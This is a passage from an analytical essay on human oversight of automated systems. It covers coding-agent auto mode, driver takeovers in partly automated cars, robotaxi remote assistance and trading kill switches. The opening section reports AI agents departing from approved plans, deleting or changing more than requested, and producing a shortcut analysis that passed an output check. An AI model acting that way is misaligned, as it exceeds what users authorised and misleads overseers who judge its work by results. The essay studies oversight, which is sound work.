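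### Moving control to goals, plans and limits

A developer who turns on auto mode formally gives up control, since they no longer have to approve each command. In practice they lose little, because manual approval stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, and fewer as the session went on. It matters more whether the developer gains control anywhere else.

The user's instructions now matter more because the automated check uses them to determine what the user has authorised. Its typical mistake is to infer consent that the user never gave. A developer can help both the agent and the check by writing "delete the local branches, leave the remote ones alone" instead of "clean up the branches", which doesn't specify which branches to delete. A better model can't entirely prevent these mistakes, because only the user knows what they agreed to.

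People could also approve an agent's plan, since they do read plans. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. Grigorev's agent had a good plan, to delete only the duplicates, but changed its method halfway through. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Approving a plan would be more useful if the harness then stopped the agent whenever it departed from that plan. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than requested, and 57 per cent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

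Some failures will get past both the check and the plan. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the agent would have passed if the team had looked only at the output. A permission prompt would not have caught the error, because every command was harmless. Someone who knew the method found it by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

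The lab's lead researcher also had an easier way to spot problems in another task, which involved classifying leg movements. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. Someone who knows how flies walk can learn more from a glance at this plot than from pages of logs. But the plot still looks fine if the agent shifts all its labels by a single video frame.

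Limits on what an agent can do and ways to undo its actions help most in cases like the two deletions. A token that works for only one project, a backup the agent can't reach and a 48-hour delay all work whether or not anybody is paying attention. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem on this principle. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it takes snapshots so that the agent can reverse its own mistakes. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The method covers only files on the user's own machine, so it would not have helped PocketOS, and it can't undo the leak of a password.

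Anthropic sets most of these limits in auto mode. Users can add rules and tell the check which systems to trust, but many will never change Anthropic's defaults. Some of the limits are also weaker than they sound. Anthropic says the check will never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but a user can still do it by leaving auto mode, which takes a keystroke or two. An organisation's administrators can choose the default mode or disable auto mode, but a company that wants a firmer limit has to set it through the agent's credentials and network access.

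Developers are not yet making up for lighter approval of their agents' actions by limiting the agents more strictly. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed restricted what their agents could access, and only a fifth logged or audited what the agents did. Those who gave their agents the most freedom approved more actions without looking closely, and were no more likely than the rest to use other safeguards.

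## Partly automated cars and the drivers who must take over

In a takeover, control passes from the system to a person while the task is under way. A driver on a motorway has only seconds to take over, because the car keeps moving while they work out what is happening, whereas a coding agent can wait indefinitely for its user to answer a prompt.

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed. The driver does the rest, including detecting hazards, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, explains in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but all require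 them to keep watching the road. At Level 3 drivers may look away, perhaps to watch a film on the car's display, but must take over when the car signals them to.

A Level 2 driver is responsible for noticing hazards, such as a stopped lorry ahead, even if the car fails to detect them. A Level 3 car has to deal with the lorry itself, and the driver is responsible for responding when the car asks them to take over. United Nations Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, and Regulation 157 covers a form of Level 3. Both are rules for approving vehicles, and national law still determines whom a court may punish or make pay after a crash.

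### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with the company's experimental driving system, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber designed the system to drive set routes by itself, but during testing an operator sat behind the wheel with much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

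| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
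| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

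The system had detected the pedestrian early enough but could not predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

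Uber had added the one-second suppression to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. If the system still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber relied on the operator to catch what the system missed, but the system didn't alert her when an emergency began. About 19 minutes before the crash, it had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she took that long to respond again, an alert 0.2 seconds before impact could not have helped.

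The operator had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity if she had been paying attention. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

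Uber had removed other protections. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely reviewed cabin video, even though its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 had found 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

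The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human is blamed, although this operator could have prevented the crash if she had been watching.

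Uber later removed the braking suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, but at the time it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

### How long drivers need

Researchers study takeovers mainly in driving simulators. A participant sits in an automated car, often while doing another task, until the car asks them to drive, and the researchers measure how long they take to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive at 70 mph on a simulated motorway and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. Drivers who had only been monitoring the car took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6. The median rose to about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading.

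Drivers take over from an automated car faster when the situation is urgent. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers also responded faster when they got an audible or vibrating alert, or had already practised a takeover in the experiment. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking at another task. Age had no consistent effect.

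Safety margins should not be based on average takeover times, because the slowest drivers are the ones who run out of time. If a car gave every driver the median time, half would need longer. Even a window long enough for 95 per cent of takeovers would leave 5,000 failures in every 100,000 requests. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so adding a fixed allowance to the average would be least adequate where drivers are already slow. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that pooling averages hides individuals who took much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

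The analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Drivers can grab the wheel before understanding why they need to take over.

The distances are easy to work out. At 130 km/h a car covers 130,000 metres in 3,600 seconds, or 36.1 metres per second.

| Time until the driver takes over | Distance covered at a steady 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds, the mean across studies | 98 metres |
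| 6.1 seconds, the median after reading in the unhurried experiment | 220 metres |
| 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| 26 seconds, the slowest driver in that experiment | 939 metres |

Until the driver has taken over, the car has to drive itself safely. A driver who has been reading cannot take over in time to avoid a car that pulls out 50 metres ahead.

### A warning period and then a stop

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive within a lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It entered into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The current speed limit is 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place.

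The regulation from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets out the takeover in stages. If the car can foresee that it will have to stop driving itself, for example because the motorway ends, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point if nobody responds. If something unexpected happens, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving while it waits, and must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a safe fallback, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. A severe failure can trigger the manoeuvre immediately.

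The car then slows with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. If the car holds its speed until the fallback begins, it covers 361 metres during the warning, for a total of 524 metres from the first request to a standstill.

A sudden danger leaves less time than that, so the system is responsible for emergencies. It must brake as hard as necessary to respond to an imminent collision, and if the driver tries to switch it off, it may stay on until the danger has passed. Uber's arrangement in Tempe was close to the reverse, because the operator was responsible for emergencies that the system could not handle without braking hard.

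Level 3 drivers may look away but not sleep. The car must find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver and, within 15 seconds, issues a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could travel for 55 seconds, or almost two kilometres at top speed, before the fallback begins. The regulation can allow this only because the system is supposed to be handling the traffic throughout.

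The fallback can itself be dangerous, because a car that can't reach the hard shoulder may stop in its lane and obstruct the traffic behind it. Stopping is still much better than handing control to a driver who isn't ready to take over. It also means the designer doesn't have to find a warning period long enough for even the slowest drivers.

### Autopilot and the recall

Level 2 systems are far more common, but they don't give the driver comparable notice when they miss a hazard. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined this problem in Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA set aside 165 of them because another vehicle was at fault, and 81 because Autopilot was unrelated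 or not fully engaged.

In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA could estimate for 109 of these crashes how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten seconds in 19. Most simulator drivers need less time than that to take over in an emergency, but these drivers apparently hadn't noticed the hazard. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

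These figures cover only crashes, so they don't measure how often Autopilot drivers intervened in time. But drivers in those crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks, which shows that the checks were too weak.

NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot shared control with the driver. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Rival systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering assistance and resumed it afterwards. In 55 of the crashes examined in detail, the driver seemed to have switched off the automated steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept running. Most of those cars crashed within five seconds.

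In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and changed their software remotely. Teslarati reports that the update added checks when drivers used automated steering off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was enough. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

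We can't calculate a crash rate from the twenty crashes alone, and the remedy may have prevented others. But drivers don't have to use an optional setting, and the test suggests that the update did little to restrain those most determined to avoid supervision.

Concern has since spread to Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving, which can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. NHTSA has been investigating the system since October 2025 over traffic violations and crashes, and in March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation into how the system performs in poor visibility. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026)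 reported on a fatal crash in New Jersey. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but this does not establish why the car left its side of the road.

### Cameras that watch the driver

One response is to have the car check the driver's attention continuously. In July 2026, the European Union began requiring a camera that watches the driver's face (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*). The requirement stems from *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the EU's general vehicle-safety law, which provides for systems that warn distracted drivers.

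The Tempe data give some idea of what such a camera might do. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A camera set to warn her after three seconds would have done so repeatedly. Its last warning would have come about three seconds before impact, roughly as long as she had needed for her earlier takeover. The earlier warnings would probably have helped more, if they had made her put the phone away or had alerted a supervisor.

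Two fatal crashes in 2024 are less encouraging. Both involved Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system that monitors the driver. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that a driver in San Antonio was looking at the car's central display just before hitting a stationary car at 74 mph. In Philadelphia, a drunk driver looking at a phone hit two stationary cars. Three people died in the two crashes, and neither the drivers nor their cars braked.

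The NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise system contributed to both crashes. CBT News reports that the board also found that Ford's driver monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction and that an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented either crash. A camera can measure where a driver is looking more easily than whether the driver is following the traffic or fit to take over, so a drunk driver looking straight ahead might pass the check.

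Researchers can't tell from crashes and online videos how many lapses the cameras prevent. To measure that, they would need to compare similar drivers on similar roads with the warnings on and off, and record missed hazards as well as glances. For now, the evidence supports using a camera to detect an absent or inattentive driver, but it doesn't support assuming that a driver who passes the camera's checks is ready to take over.

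Few systems legally allow drivers to look away from the road yet. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval under Regulation 157 in Germany in December 2021, but Ford's first eyes-off system is due in 2028, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). Until then, Ford's customers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road, a kind of monitoring that Bainbridge considered people bad at.

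### Could partial automation still save lives?

Supporters of these systems can fairly object that investigators see the crashes that happen but not the ones the systems prevent. Unaided drivers also get distracted, drink and fall asleep. Even if partial automation prevented ten crashes for every one it caused, investigators would still have many serious crashes to examine.

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, but they can't show whether Autopilot makes driving safer. NHTSA notes that Tesla usually counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash, because a car may lack a mobile signal or lose its antenna in the impact. Undercounting would distort the comparison only if it affected the two kinds of driving differently. People also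 choose when to use Autopilot, which is a bigger problem because motorway miles are generally safer than city ones.

The crash counts used against Tesla are also hard to compare with those of its rivals. Most rivals rely mainly on customers to report crashes, whereas Tesla's cars report many automatically, so Tesla would look worse even if its cars were equally safe. NHTSA accepted that reporting differed but thought this did not fully explain the gap. It based its finding of a defect on how the crashes happened rather than on a simple comparison of totals.

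The NTSB is more sceptical about the benefits. A Claims Journal headline from April 2026 summarises its view as "Hands-Free Driving Systems Do Not Improve Safety". The benefits of partial automation are hard to isolate, partly because cars that have it usually also have automatic emergency braking, which can prevent crashes while the driver keeps steering. In Volvo's simulations, emergency braking alone avoided most of the Tempe collisions. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise was active. To show that partial automation itself saves lives, a manufacturer would have to compare it with a human driving the same car on the same roads with emergency braking on.

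## Driverless taxis and the remote staff who answer their questions

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has nobody on board who could take over the driving. It operates at SAE Level 4, so it does all the driving within a defined area and has to bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Alphabet's Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, employs remote staff who answer questions from its cars. The staff influence a car mainly through their answers, since they don't drive the cars or watch them on the road.

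### How a car asks for help

Companies call this work remote assistance, to distinguish it from remote driving, in which someone steers and brakes from a distance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, explains that staff can only offer information or advice to Aurora's driverless lorries, and that a lorry that gets no answer should still be safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

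Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes his company's version in a letter published together with Interiano's:

1. The car meets something unclear and sends a question, along with video from its cameras. It may do this as a precaution even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the question to a free worker who is certified to answer that type.
3. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases it finds the answer before the worker does.
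4. If the worker answers first, the car checks the advice against current conditions and either follows or rejects it.
5. The worker goes back to the pool and takes the next question, usually from a different car.

Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the worker to suggest a path around an obstacle. In one case Waymo published, a worker suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter, and the car waited for the cyclist to pass before taking it.

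Waymo's staff aren't quite "in the loop", because a car can resolve its own question and drive on, or "on the loop", because they get involved only after a car contacts them. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people did badly, and they don't have to take over a moving car within seconds, as a Level 3 driver might. But the car determines when a person gets involved, and it may never request help if it has high confidence in a wrong decision.

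Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. About half the staff work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A specialist team, based only in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing.

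A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds to or from a centre abroad. A question and its answer therefore take up to half a second to travel, during which a car at 35 mph covers about eight metres. This delay would matter a great deal if the worker were steering, but it matters much less for advice because the worker already needs several seconds to look and reply, and the car handles braking and evasive manoeuvres itself.

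### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its stop arms out. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

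So the car had behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer, and its ability to reject bad advice didn't help. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, as it did with the cyclist. But when it asks whether a bus's signals are active, it is presumably unsure, and it has less evidence to check the answer against.

A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes". Here it sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have held the car up for a short time. Waymo could ask a second worker to confirm any "No" to this question, though cars would wait longer and its staff would have more work.

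The NTSB has not said why the worker got it wrong. The video may have been unclear, or the worker may have misread a prompt that combined the questions of whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on. Four drivers had also just passed the bus as if it weren't loading. A slow overseas connection can't be the cause because the worker was in Michigan.

Waymo's software had already caused similar violations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that made cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights and stop arm were still active. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and said it believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month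 after the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until they could obey the law.

The district eventually documented 19 violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In one, a car paused and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted came after the update. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations around school buses since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. The NTSB was still investigating in November.

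It would help to know how many of these cars had requested advice and what the staff told them. A single wrong answer shows that the car's checks can fail, but not how often the staff are wrong.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that the car should go, a precaution dating from the company's early deployments. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

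SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised the effects after a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The same surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, and city officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour.

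Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. At least some of them could evidently do that, so it is unclear why they hadn't done it sooner. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says this affects whether the cars count as Level 4. A car that keeps moving safely or parks while it waits for help is Level 4. If it pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. He has been asking for a minimum standard for a safe stop.

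Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith also suspected that robotaxi companies are bad at sorting and assigning questions when there are too many. Some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so the order of the answers mattered.

### Why seventy people can be plenty, and then far too few

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help, so these figures are illustrative. If 70 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a question, together they can answer 8,400 an hour. If 3,000 cars each send one question an hour, the staff are busy only 36 per cent of the time.

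Now suppose a blackout makes 1,000 of the cars ask every five minutes, while the other 2,000 still ask once an hour.

| | Questions per hour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 cars asking every five minutes | 12,000 |
| 2,000 cars asking hourly | 2,000 |
| Total arriving | 14,000 |
| Total the staff can answer | 8,400 |
| Growth of the backlog | 5,600 |

After ten minutes, 933 questions are waiting. The staff answer 140 a minute, so a car that joins the queue then will wait nearly seven minutes. After an hour, the wait will be 40 minutes.

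This assumes that cars keep sending questions at the same rate while they wait. If each car sends no more questions until it gets an answer, the queue stops growing and the wait levels off at a little over four minutes. That would still be bad for traffic, because nearly half of the 1,000 affected cars would be waiting at any moment.

A reviewer's workload depends on how many questions arrive and how long each one takes. A company that plans for an average day can easily have enough staff if cars run into trouble independently, but in a blackout they all run into the same trouble at once. Waymo says it plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, which would not predict a blackout caused by a substation fire.

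In the example, Waymo could keep up by having 117 people on duty, or by getting each affected car to ask at most once every nine and a half minutes or so. It has mostly chosen to reduce the questions. It now tells its cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer checks, and it has introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Fewer questions also give staff fewer chances to catch a mistake. That is a reasonable trade-off if staff were nearly always confirming what the car would have done anyway, but only Waymo has the records to show whether they were.

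Waymo is also growing, and an October 2026 headline in Claims Journal reports plans for a fleet of 20,000 cars. If each car sent one question an hour, the fleet would send more than twice as many as 70 people could answer, even on an ordinary day. Waymo says its cars send fewer questions per mile as the software improves.

### What seven companies told the Senate

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies with 14 questions about their remote staff. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to disclose how often staff step in to help.

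| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre, or approve one the car proposes | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car, and as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
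| Waymo | Advise; a US team could also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |

The inquiry also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff, and the only one where a large share of the remote staff had no US driving licence. Its staff in the Philippines hold local licences and learn US road rules in training. Markey's office regards this as a serious risk, but it doesn't show that these staff make more mistakes than their American colleagues. The only publicly documented wrong answer came from staff in Michigan.

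No federal standard limits communication delays. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research on how much delay is safe for remote advice. Its warning that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation doesn't fit well with the companies' account, in which remote staff aren't supposed to prevent collisions. The companies also say their cars will stop somewhere safe if the connection fails, but the cars that stalled in San Francisco give some reason to doubt that they always do.

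The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their cars get remote help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of questions isn't material, since the cars resolve most of them on their own. May Mobility thought the figures could mislead because companies count differently. Motional revealed a little more than the others, describing what its remote sessions were about but not how many there were. In 2022, about 90 per cent of them concerned unusual stationary obstacles. Now about 6 per cent do, because its cars have learned to get round them.

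Waymo has a point about raw counts, but it could publish how many answers its cars followed. The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often staff answer questions. If 70 people answered a question every 30 seconds all week, they would answer about 1.4 million, or one for every three miles that Waymo's cars drive. The true rate must be lower, and could be one answer every thirty miles or one every three thousand.

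The share of questions that staff answer incorrectly would be even more useful for judging human control. Waymo probably has a good estimate, because it logs every exchange and supervisors check samples, but it didn't include the figure in its letter. TÜV SÜD, an outside firm, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines.

The letters show how differently the companies treat fatigue. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures whether answers are correct and how long staff take to give them. It also suspends a worker's certification immediately after a mistake until they have retrained. This should keep standards up, but it may also make staff reluctant to admit mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

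### California's new rules

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new driverless-vehicle rules that address several of these problems. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Companies must also report immobilised cars.

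Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a risk of injury, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the rules for remote staff, and a companion DMV regulation applies them to commercial services as well. A company must explain how it assigns questions and how it decides how many people must be available. It may assign a question only to someone trained and certified for that type. Remote staff must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and keep it there, which gives them a kill switch for a single car. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence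 that its system is acceptably safe, which must include the average and maximum delays between cars and staff.

These rules make companies explain their staffing to the regulator, but set no minimum number of staff, no maximum time for answering a car and no maximum rate of wrong answers. The 30-second limit covers a firefighter's call to the company, but not a request from a car. Remote staff need only "a valid driver's license", and the section doesn't specify which country must have issued it. An earlier draft would have required them to have a special permit, but Sidley notes that the final version requires this only of remote drivers.

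Federal law might override some of this. In May 2026 Congress was considering the SELF-DRIVE Act, which would stop states from restricting driverless vehicles whose manufacturer had prepared a safety case. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was drafting a law to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

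### How safe are the cars?

Waymo's cars don't crash often, despite what happened in Austin and during the blackout. In their first 127 million miles without a driver, they were involved in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) mentions a newer company figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

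Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they depend on how it estimated the human crash rate. But the difference is tenfold, so its cars would still have the lower crash rate even if the comparison were considerably biased in their favour. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker because fatal crashes are rare. Sidley cites research suggesting that it takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, or about a hundred million every six months.

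A low crash rate is mainly evidence that the car drives well by itself, because the remote staff's job isn't to prevent collisions. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

The figures also leave out most of the failures described in this section. Passing the bus in Austin doesn't count as a crash because the car didn't hit anyone, and neither does holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require knowing how often each passes a stopped school bus when encountering one. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin had human drivers, so the human rate may well be high.

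Something similar happened on freeways in 2026. Rivers reports eight incidents involving Waymo cars and closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Some cars drove into active construction zones. Another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, but California judged the risk to construction workers an "imminent hazard" and banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The company then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It issued a second recall the same day because cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

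Remote staff could have kept a car out of a closed lane only if the car had first sent them a question about it or someone else had alerted them. A ban on freeway trips works even when the car's software is confident and nobody is available to answer.

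## Automated trading, preset limits and kill switches

Financial firms rely heavily on automatic limits because their software trades too fast for a person to check each decision. In algorithmic trading, a trader typically enters a large "parent" order, such as an instruction to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day. A person can approve this order, but software then divides it into small "child" orders and chooses when to send each one to an exchange.

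The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an error at the bank Citigroup in May 2021, when the bank's software began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27. By the time staff cancelled the parent order at 14:45, the software had generated 1,066,493 child orders. Someone who spent one second approving each of them would have needed more than 12 days without a break.

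Firms therefore set hard limits before trading starts, have staff monitor trades in real time, and keep a kill switch for emergencies. The monitoring often depends on the limits. In the 2021 incident, a bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders, so the staff who were supposed to respond to its alerts never received any.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

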